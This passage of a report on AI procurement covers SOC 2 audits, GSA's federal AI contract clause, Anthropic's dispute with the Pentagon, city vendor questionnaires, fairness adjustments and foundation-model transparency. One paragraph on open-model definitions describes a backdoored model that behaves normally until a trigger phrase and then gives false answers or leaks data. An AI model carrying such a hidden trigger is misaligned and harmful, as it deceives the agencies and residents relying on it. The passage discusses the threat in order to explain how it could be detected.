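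Since each vendor writes its own controls, two vendors with clean reports may offer different levels of security. Each month, one might review which employees can read customers' conversations, while the other does so once a year. Both can pass if the accountant considers their controls adequate and finds that the vendors followed them.

Some software companies now sell ready-made security policies, collect much of the evidence automatically and introduce the vendor to an auditor. This can save an honest vendor weeks of work. But it also makes it easy for a vendor to adopt a policy that its staff never read, and an auditor that depends on these introductions has a reason not to ask awkward questions. Accounting firms review one another's work, but a buyer sees little of those reviews and has no equivalent of FedRAMP's confidential channel, through which an assessor could reveal that the vendor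 had withheld information.

It is hard to say how often SOC 2 reports are misleading. DeLancey compared a large sample of accessibility reports with the products they described, but outsiders can't easily do the same with SOC 2 reports because vendors usually show them only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

A city that receives a SOC 2 report for its permit chatbot should first check which companies the report covers. The vendor may leave out its suppliers' controls, including those of the cloud company that stores residents' questions and the developer whose model answers them. The report could then be accurate but omit most of the places where those questions go, so the city would also need to ask for the suppliers' reports.

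## How did AI vendors respond to US federal contract terms?

AI vendors have so far responded to the US government's newest contract terms mainly by getting them changed. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency behind the one-dollar AI deals, published a draft clause for AI contracts in March 2026, revised it in June and put a third version into effect on October 19. GSA dropped a ban on foreign components, most of its rules on political neutrality, and duties that many developers of open models could not have met, but it kept the right to test the AI it buys. Anthropic refused separate terms from the Pentagon, and the two were still in court in late November.

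### Three versions of a clause

The clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, sets terms for companies that sell AI through GSA's contracts. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. It let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that federal agencies had recently been ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company rejected similar wording.

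The draft also required vendors to follow "Unbiased AI Principles", which agencies must apply under a July 2025 executive order against what the White House calls "woke AI". A model had to answer factual questions truthfully and could not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A vendor that lost its contract for breaking these principles would have had to pay the government's reasonable costs of removing the system, with no cap.

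Other terms would have helped auditors. A system had to summarise the steps it took to reach an answer, explain why it chose one model over another, and link to its sources. Agencies could export their records in a form complete enough to rebuild them in another product. But an agency and a vendor could agree to change the terms on portability, model updates and even lawful use in an individual order. They could not change the terms on foreign AI, neutrality or government testing, so those were probably GSA's priorities.

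| Subject | March draft | Main changes in June | In effect since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | GSA contracts for AI | Only where a large language model processes government data | Explicitly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools, but not a contractor's internal AI |
| Foreign components | Banned | Incidental ones allowed if they bring no risk of foreign control | Foreign-control terms remain, with some relief for open AI |
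| Open models | No separate treatment | Open-source components could count as incidental | Separate definitions for fully open and open-weight models |
| Political neutrality | Unbiased AI Principles | Principles kept | List removed, "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time, suspension until the vendor fixes problems | Same limit on suspension | Automated tests, suspension at any time |
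| Notice of model changes | Seven days for changes for the worse, early access to a new model | – | Seven days for changes for the worse, early access to a new model |
| Liability for removing the system | No cap | Cap, and a chance to fix problems before termination | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider it relies on | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Only subcontractors that handle government data |

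GSA issued the October text as a "class deviation", which lets it use new wording before making a formal rule. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA's buyers can also add the clause to existing contracts. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a rule, which would involve another round of public comments and give vendors another chance to change it.

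### Which requests succeeded?

The first term GSA dropped was the ban on foreign components. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, pointed out that even American companies employ developers overseas, train on international data and use foreign open-source components. In June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to maximise the use of American AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source code or published research, if they posed no risk of foreign control (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

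The flow-down terms, which the main contractor has to pass on to its suppliers, took longer to settle. The June revision defined four kinds of supplier, including developers and operators, and gave each its own terms. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms applied to companies that might have no part in the government's contract. For example, a firm that built a benefits chatbot on a model it downloaded for free would have needed the model's developer to accept federal terms, though the developer might not know that the firm exists.

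Nvidia told GSA that this would exclude open models from federal contracts, as Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported. PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, also called the flow-down terms unworkable for open-weight developers. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted GSA to exempt open developers that don't host a service themselves. In July Nvidia had joined more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, in a letter defending open-weight models, partly because they help users avoid dependence on one provider. (Nvidia also sells the chips on which many people run such models.)

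Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted this principle in October, when it required contractors to pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that only publishes a model doesn't handle that data, so it no longer has to sign the terms.

Industry and civil-liberties groups both opposed the Unbiased AI Principles. In its August comments, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that contractors that only operate another company's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and two other groups objected in a joint letter. When GSA removed the list of principles, Tillipman, the procurement scholar who warned about the one-dollar deals, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026,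 *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

But the executive order still binds agencies, and vendors must still supply documents about the principles when asked. The government can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she didn't know exactly what that meant and worried that officials could use it to exclude content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought an official could use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts.

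Tillipman secured a more technical change. At a GSA hearing in July, she proposed a test for deciding which records of an agency's AI use deserve protection. The October clause has a very similar test, which covers records that, alone or together, reveal how the government works. For example, a thousand harmless questions about one foreign port might together reveal that an agency is planning something there.

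GSA did not grant other requests. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It said it was irrational to make platform providers responsible for models they don't control. GSA kept the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause and now requires it to use "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors. BSA, a software industry association, asked for a wider exception for commercial products. GSA instead extended the clause to document and productivity tools in which AI is a material feature, which closes part of the gap that memorandum M-25-22 left for AI in common office software. PSC had wanted GSA to phase the clause in, but vendors got only three weeks between the final text and its effective date.

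More than 75 comments were submitted over the summer, and many made the same points, so it's hard to attribute a change to any one of them. But vendors as a group clearly had influence. Most of the terms they got removed would have done little for auditability. A ban on foreign components, for example, doesn't help anyone check a chatbot's answers. The two exceptions came in June, when GSA exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and capped vendors' liability. Both changes reduce the consequences for a vendor of having a poor product.

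### What the clause counts as open

The October clause has fixed definitions of open models and components. The law firm Wiley set them out in an October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*:

| Term | What the public can get | Must the contractor pass on foreign-control terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | The architecture, the parameters, all the code for training and running the model, and the data for training, validation and testing | No |
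| Open-weight model | The parameters, but not the training code and data | Yes, to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open-LLM component | The source code of a component, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it | No |

The foreign-control terms concern where a model comes from, who owns it and which country's law applies to its maker. If a contractor sells an agency a chatbot and hires a hosting company to run the model, the hosting company is a subcontractor because it handles the agency's questions. The contractor must pass these terms on to the hosting company if only the model's weights are public, but not if the model is fully open. The rest of the clause applies to the hosting company either way.

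GSA probably drew the line there because outsiders can check a model more thoroughly when they have its training data and code. A hostile developer could train a model to behave normally until someone types a particular phrase, and then to give false answers or leak data. An investigator with the training data could search for the examples that taught the model this behaviour, and one who also had the code could remove them and retrain the model. Someone with only the weights can run the model as often as they like but may never think of the right phrase, so knowing who made the model matters more.

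This reasoning is sound but limited, because few people will ever search a training set of trillions of words. A dishonest developer could also publish clean data but train the model on other data, and nobody would know without repeating the training at great expense. The relief therefore goes to models that people could inspect, whether or not anyone has done so.

The definitions also leave a gap for models whose code is public but whose training data is partly private. Such a model can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, but it is not fully open under GSA's. It may not be an open-weight model either, because that term describes models whose training code is not public. A contractor that wants to use such a model would be wise to ask how GSA will treat it.

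The relief is too small to make developers more open. It saves a contractor some paperwork with its subcontractors, but a developer that publishes its training data may lose much of its competitive advantage and face copyright claims. The clause also doesn't give open models extra points in a competition. It helps openness mainly because it no longer hinders contractors that already want to use open models.

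### What the government can still check

The government can run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. GSA's March draft required the vendor to provide an interface for running these tests on the live system, as set up for government users. The government didn't have to share its questions. Both conditions make a test much more informative, because the version an agency uses may differ from the one in the vendor's published results, and a vendor that knows the questions can tune its model to answer them.

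Agencies still have to exercise this right, and most don't consistently check the accessibility of what they buy. Since most agencies use the same few models, GSA could do much of the testing for them, as the library alliance did for its members.

Vendors must also report a change within seven days if it is a "material change that materially increases" bias, or if it weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate or useful. This is faster and more specific than Washington, DC's 30-day rule, but the vendor is the first to judge what is material. If an update raised a benefits chatbot's error rate from 8% to 12%, the vendor might consider that immaterial, or might not notice it because it never tested the update on questions about benefits. In the March draft, the seven days began only when the contractor identified the change, which gave vendors a reason not to look hard for one.

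Early access to the replacement model partly makes up for this. Under the March draft, vendors were to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, while the old one was still running. An agency could ask both versions the same questions and find the extra errors itself. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the final clause's combination of notice, early access and buyer-run tests, because it links a promise to something the buyer can check.

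If a test goes badly, the government can suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June terms, a suspension could last only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. An agency can therefore act before resolving its dispute with the vendor, which FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't do with Microsoft's GCC High. But the threat of suspension is credible only if staff have another model to use.

The financial penalty is modest. If the government ends a $2 million order because of the vendor's failings, the vendor owes at most $500,000 towards the cost of removing the system. The vendor also loses the rest of the order, which may cost it more.

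Checks on suppliers further down the chain depend more on paperwork. According to Wiley, contractors show compliance through the terms they pass on, attestations from their subcontractors and records of their efforts to vet them. They must also report their own material violations within 72 hours. Careful contractors could learn something useful from this process, but others could collect the attestations without checking whether they are true.

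### What vendors can keep to themselves

This clause doesn't require a vendor to publish its model's weights, training data or source code. The March draft required only enough "existing commercial documentation" to show compliance, so a vendor could reuse material it already gave other customers. The draft also required summaries of the steps behind an answer, not a full record. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected even to that level of detail, because a contractor can't force a model's developer to provide it.

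The March draft gave the public less information than it gave the government. Officials had to keep confidential documents secret unless a law required disclosure, and they could share test results with the vendor but had no duty to publish them. The clause gave a person who received bad advice from a federal chatbot no way to find out how often the chatbot makes mistakes. The EU model clauses are better in this respect because they let the buyer publish an audit's conclusions.

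### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

Before its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Anthropic loosened its other terms for national security work, according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

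The Pentagon argues that military software must be available for every lawful purpose, and that a model with its vendor's restrictions built in could fail during an operation. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Both concerns are reasonable. A buyer who can't agree with a seller normally goes elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. The courts are considering the harder question of whether the government could also label Anthropic a security risk.

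The courts have disagreed so far, partly because Hegseth issued the two designations under different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That designation restricts the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain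 risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). At the start of December, one of the two designations against Anthropic had been struck down and the other upheld.

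On September 10, eight days after the 180-day limit ran out, the Pentagon had still not finished replacing Anthropic's model. Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other vendors' models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Whatever one thinks of the dispute, the Pentagon's experience is a good argument for interoperability.

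It is less clear whether the replacements are better. Michael said users of Maven, a military data system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had been a leading figure on the Pentagon's side. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. That official mainly blamed the government's AI platform, which didn't let staff build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

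The Pentagon wasn't asking for openness, and GSA's March draft combined useful testing rights with political tests of a model's answers. Advocates of using government purchasing power to promote openness should expect officials to use it for other purposes too.

### Have any products changed?

No vendor appears to have announced a new product, version or document in response to the GSA clause since October. By early December the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, and GSA had not planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts until November 6, so many vendors had probably not yet signed it.

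The Pentagon's demands have had more visible results, although these came before October and were separate versions for the government. By September, military staff were using government-tuned models from other AI companies on the department's platform. In the vendor model, making a separate version produces no spillover.

Some vendors may avoid the clause by selling to agencies through contracts that GSA doesn't run. Companies warned in August that they might have to do this. If many did, the clause would change where agencies buy AI without changing the AI itself.

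The seven-day notices may provide the first real evidence of an effect. A vendor that must report when an update weakens its guardrails has a reason to test for this before release, and that testing could also benefit its other customers, since most of them use the same model. Officials could compare the notices with their own test results to see whether vendors catch these problems and start to fix them before release. Outsiders could make this comparison only if agencies published both the notices and the test results.

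## What do AI vendors disclose when buyers ask?

Many US cities now send vendors written questions about AI before they buy it. Vendors usually explain what a product is for, but they seldom give enough detail about its training data or accuracy for a buyer to check their claims. City staff also acquire a lot of AI without asking vendors any questions.

### A form with 23 questions

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote one of the most widely used sets of questions for AI vendors, the AI FactSheet. Its 23 questions cover subjects such as intended use, training data and performance, and vendors answer in their own words. In practice, a vendor has to fill in the form to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms, but its reviewers mainly check them for completeness rather than accuracy.

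*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers on a rubric published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, on which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means specific information. The study also included interviews with nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

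Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One company that sells software for spotting objects in cities wrote that its datasets "were collected with proprietary methods". A chatbot vendor did somewhat better by explaining that it used pages its government customers had published on their websites. A city could infer what kind of text the chatbot had learned from, but not which governments had published it or how old it was.

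Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. Eighteen of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. No form got the top score for performance, and no vendor reported an evaluation that used a public dataset. When vendors gave a figure, it was often something like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

An accuracy figure means little without the test questions. Suppose a vendor tested its permit chatbot on 80 questions about office hours and 20 about which permit a project needs. If the chatbot got 79 of the first group right and 11 of the second, its accuracy would be 90%. But a city that bought it to answer questions about which permit a project needs would get a wrong answer 45% of the time.

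Other vendors answered the performance question with a business benefit. One claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful for a buyer to know but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

### Why the answers are so thin

Vendors treat the form partly as an advertisement. The registry works as a marketplace, and one vendor told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Some buyers encourage this. A city finance specialist said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem. A page about test data may therefore not interest the person who decides on the purchase.

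The form is also public, and vendors expect competitors to obtain whatever they tell a government, through freedom of information requests if necessary. One vendor said it would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors also worry about legal liability. These are understandable reasons to keep a system's design secret, but weaker reasons to leave out its accuracy, since a vendor with a good result would normally want to advertise it. Some vendors that leave the field blank may have poor results, and others may never have run a proper test, but the buyer can't tell which.

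Many vendors also don't know the answers. A company that builds a chatbot on GPT-4 can't describe GPT-4's training data, because OpenAI hasn't told it. Some interviewees suggested adding standard answers for the most common models. This would save time, but the standard answer on training data would still be mostly empty. Using another company's model doesn't excuse missing test results, because the vendor can still test its own chatbot by asking it questions.

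Kuehnert and colleagues are more hopeful about what happens after a vendor submits the form. Vendors and agencies both described the form as the start of a conversation in which more information comes out. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". Even a vague answer, such as that the vendor controls bias through mandatory human review, lets the city ask a better question, such as who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system.

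This is plausible, but the evidence is a few people's recollections. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and interviewed people who had chosen to take part in its work, so other vendors may be less forthcoming. They also didn't measure how often follow-up questions produced the missing facts. Another drawback of relying on conversations is that the next city has to start again unless the first one shares what it learned.

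Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify products based on the form alone, and that cities combine the form with pilots, independent audits and their own tests. Buyers need to check accessibility conformance reports for the same reason, but they can at least compare the product with a detailed published standard.

### Purchases that nobody reviews

Questionnaires only help if buyers send them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They concluded that cities get most of their AI without a formal competition. They didn't count purchases, so "most" is an impression from the interviews, but their examples show how easily cities can acquire AI without reviewing it.

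The simplest way to avoid procurement review is to buy something cheap. Cities let staff make small purchases with a government payment card, often without a specialist seeing them beforehand. A procurement director explained that the cost limits were meant to direct attention to the riskiest projects. Price may be a sensible measure of risk for office furniture, but a free AI tool can do a lot of damage. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper way to get people's consent to collect their data. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential city business, and the vendor could then have used that information to improve its models.

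Donations can avoid review in the same way. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".

A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated. This saves months of work, but the second city often accepts the terms as they stand. Cities that piggyback on a contract for a permit chatbot, for example, may get the right to audit it only if the first city negotiated that right.

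Staff in several cities said vendors had added AI features to software the cities already owned and wouldn't let them opt out.

Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which could cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. The review worked best where every purchase already went through one central system. Because of this, an employee of one such city was fairly confident of catching any AI system. In another city, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting the IT office, which sometimes found out only afterwards.

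### When a vendor refuses to answer

Johnson and colleagues heard about some helpful vendors. One drone company was open about where its technology performed poorly, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places. But the researchers heard many more stories of vendors refusing to share information. Vendors cited intellectual property when cities asked them to complete a FactSheet. Some wouldn't reveal whether they trained their models on city data, or how accuracy differed between demographic groups.

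What a city could do when a vendor withheld information depended partly on who had authority inside the city government. One city had made its AI review mandatory for every purchase, and its IT director cancelled a purchase when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and their colleagues went ahead with vendors that had failed to meet the city's standards. A mayor can give reviewers the authority to block a purchase without any change in the market.

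A city's authority matters less once it depends on the product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but video call software is easy to replace. Several others couldn't turn off new AI features in office software that they used citywide. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

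A vendor also won't necessarily change its product if a city walks away, since it can often do without one city's business. The refusals Johnson and colleagues describe suggest that many vendors expected to sell without answering, and they often did.

Staff who got answers sometimes couldn't use them. A privacy manager said they had asked vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model explains. The manager then had no idea whether the number was good. Several employees wanted clear thresholds, or an outside body to check products for them.

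Some cities did their own checks instead. One had bought a system that detects gunshots from sound, and the vendor neither shared evaluations nor explained how to evaluate the system. So city staff devised their own measures and monitored it. This took effort but didn't require the vendor's cooperation.

### Can a buyer correct a system it can't see into?

A buyer that can't change a vendor's model may still be able to adjust the results. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for a public college in Ontario. The college uses a commercial AI platform to predict which new students are unlikely to complete their programme, so that advisers can contact them early. The college sees a score for each student but knows little about how the platform produces it.

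The researchers couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's records of 168,550 new students and treated it as a black box. They applied six published methods for making scores fairer between groups and measured the effects on 42,138 students whose records they kept out of the training.

The table gives the share of students who did not complete their programme but whom the system expected to succeed. Advisers would never have contacted these students.

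| Adjustment | Domestic | International | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% | 56% | 41% |
| One new pass mark for everyone | 50% | 56% | 61% | 45% |
| A separate small model for each group | 44% | 56% | 56% | 41% |
| Borderline cases decided in favour of the smallest group | 38% | 58% | 50% | 34% |
| Predictions reversed if they seem biased | 44% | 55% | 84% | 73% |
| Corrections for the smallest group | 44% | 77% | 56% | 41% |
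| Equal share of each group expected to succeed | 16% | 9% | 12% | 12% |

The method that reverses seemingly biased predictions produced the most misleading result. With it, the system correctly predicted success for 99.8% of the women and 99.5% of the men who went on to succeed, so a dashboard tracking this measure would show almost perfect equality. But the system did this by predicting success for nearly everyone, and it missed 84% of the women who needed help. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the official measure improves while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

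Two methods helped the wrong group because the researchers had set them up to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted that 92% of them would succeed, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of the methods raised the figure for international students to 96%, which hid even more struggling international students from advisers.

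The last method in the table missed far fewer students, but only because it flagged about half of the college. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have had to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term.

The college could have corrected some of these mistakes without seeing the model. It had the scores and knew which students had finished, so it could have noticed that international students were not the group with low scores. When the researchers set the borderline-case method to favour the group with the lowest expected success instead, the gap between domestic and international students fell from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points. But the system then missed 50% of the domestic students who didn't finish, up from 44%.

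But the college couldn't change how the platform chose or trained its model. It also couldn't do much for students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that included non-binary students. The data included only 154 students in this group, and none of the six methods worked well for them.

This is good evidence that adjusting scores is a poor substitute for a better model, but not that access to the model would have solved the problem. Mathematicians have proved that when groups succeed at different rates, no method can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, even with access to the model. McConvey and colleagues also didn't test what the college could have achieved with full control, and their replica may make different errors from the real system. The college itself introduced one flaw by defining success so that students who transferred elsewhere counted as failures.

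The college eventually learns which students finished, but a city with a permit chatbot doesn't automatically learn which answers were wrong. To find out, it would need the chatbot's logs and staff who could check a sample of them for errors.

### Do the largest developers disclose more as demand grows?

Much of the information missing from vendors' forms would have to come from the companies that make foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as GPT, on which other firms build products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored these companies three times for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each company gets a point for each of 100 items it discloses adequately, such as the size of its training data. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

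| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Businesses and governments bought far more AI in 2025 than in 2023, but the average score was only slightly higher. The fall since 2024 is harder to interpret because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. Two of the newly added companies, xAI and Midjourney, also lowered the average by scoring just 14.

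Other signs point to a real decline, however. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. Some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but it didn't for the 2025 edition.

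The four companies that sell their models mainly to other businesses averaged 68, more than double the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 and Amazon 39. The difference between the two groups is the best evidence that customers' demands matter. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

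That is a reasonable explanation, but four companies are a small sample. All four also wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise scores. Writing a report can't fully explain their scores, since Google and OpenAI did so too and scored only 41 and 35. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that focus on business customers. Anthropic scored 46, even though large customers now provide about three quarters of its revenue. Demand from businesses may make disclosure more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it.

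The detailed scores show why a chatbot vendor can't answer a city's questions about training data. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing information about the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

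Open weights don't guarantee disclosure either. The five developers whose main models had public weights scored higher on average, but two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26. Writer, which kept its weights private, scored 72.

The index covers only what companies tell the public, and large customers may learn more in confidence. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, found in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that developers increasingly share information privately, while their progress on public disclosure is uneven. Private sharing might help a bank with a large contract but probably not a small city.

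Companies seem to disclose more when asked persistent and specific questions. When the index's researchers first asked companies for reports, in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. In 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft scores and invited it to respond. The companies clarified or added to their answers on about 19 items on average, and their scores rose by about ten points.

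Each item in the index comes with an example and an explanation of what counts as an adequate answer. The GovAI Coalition could add similar examples to its FactSheet and send back any form that gives an accuracy figure without describing the test. Vendors still couldn't supply facts that OpenAI keeps from them, but they would have to describe how they tested their own chatbots or admit that they hadn't.

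## Do buyers who say they prefer open AI buy it?

Buyers who say they prefer open AI mostly haven't bought it so far. Many companies say they want more open AI, but in 2025 closed models still handled most usage and accounted for nearly all spending. France has turned a similar preference into an instruction by ordering its ministries to plan for less dependence on foreign technology. Its purchases since then have favoured French suppliers, but not necessarily open models.

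### What buyers say and what they use

In 2025 McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation published a survey of 703 technology leaders and senior developers. More than half said their organisations used open-source AI, and 76% expected to use more of it in the next few years. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and McKinsey sells advice about AI, so both had a stake in the subject. The survey also counted free programming tools as open-source AI, so a company that built a chatbot with them could truthfully say it used open-source AI even if the chatbot sent every question to a closed model.

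Records of actual use give a different picture. Frank Nagle, who studied France's 2012 circular, and Daniel Yue examined traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (the fragments of words that models process), although they cost six times as much on average. At those averages, open models' share of the spending would be:

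0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6) = 0.04

That is 4% of the money for 20% of the work.

Industry figures vary more. OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in it, reported that open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed American companies and estimated that open models made up 11% of their model use in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Each estimate suits the financial interests of the investor that published it. OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed for switching between models, so they are probably more willing than a typical bank to try an open one. But OpenRouter's records exclude models that companies run on their own servers, as buyers worried about confidential data would want to do.

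For public buyers, the best spending figures come from the French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. Its rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, published a summary on cyriellechatelain.fr that includes a government count of digital spending:

| What the French state bought | Share going to non-European suppliers |
|---|---|
| Studies and consulting | 19% |
| Development and maintenance | 23% |
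| AI software and services | 59% |
| Software for IT departments | 64% |
| Workplace software | 90% |

The count is far from complete, since it covers €2.3 billion and officials put the state's digital spending at €4.2 billion a year. It also measures nationality rather than openness, so a closed French model counts as European, and a Chinese model that a ministry downloads for free doesn't appear. Still, most of the government's recorded AI spending was already going outside Europe, even though it had warned for years about dependence on American software.

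Private companies in France have been even slower to act. The inquiry found that they now see dependence on key proprietary tools as a major risk, but that even the largest have not made reducing it a priority.

### Why the gap exists

One reason is that closed models are better at hard tasks. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and they are still some months behind. The gap matters little for a chatbot that looks up permit rules, because a model some months behind can do that well enough. It matters more to programmers, who quickly notice when a better tool comes out.

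Nagle and Yue found that users often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks, so capability alone can't explain their choices. They estimated that switching in such cases would have saved customers about $25 billion in 2025. This probably overstates the real savings, since a benchmark score may not predict how well a model does a particular company's work, and switching takes staff time.

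A small buyer may also have too little to gain. Suppose a city's permit chatbot processes 100 million tokens a month, and a closed model costs $3 per million. With illustrative but realistic prices, the city's options are:

| Option | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Closed model at $3 per million tokens | $300 |
| Open model on a shared hosting service, at a sixth of that price | $50 |
| Open model on the city's own rented server, at $20 an hour | $14,600 |

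The city could save $250 a month by choosing the shared service, which would barely cover the staff time for one meeting about the change. Running its own server would give the city the most control but would cost 49 times as much as the closed model. A bank with a thousand times the traffic would save $250,000 a month on the shared service, so it has a much stronger reason to switch.

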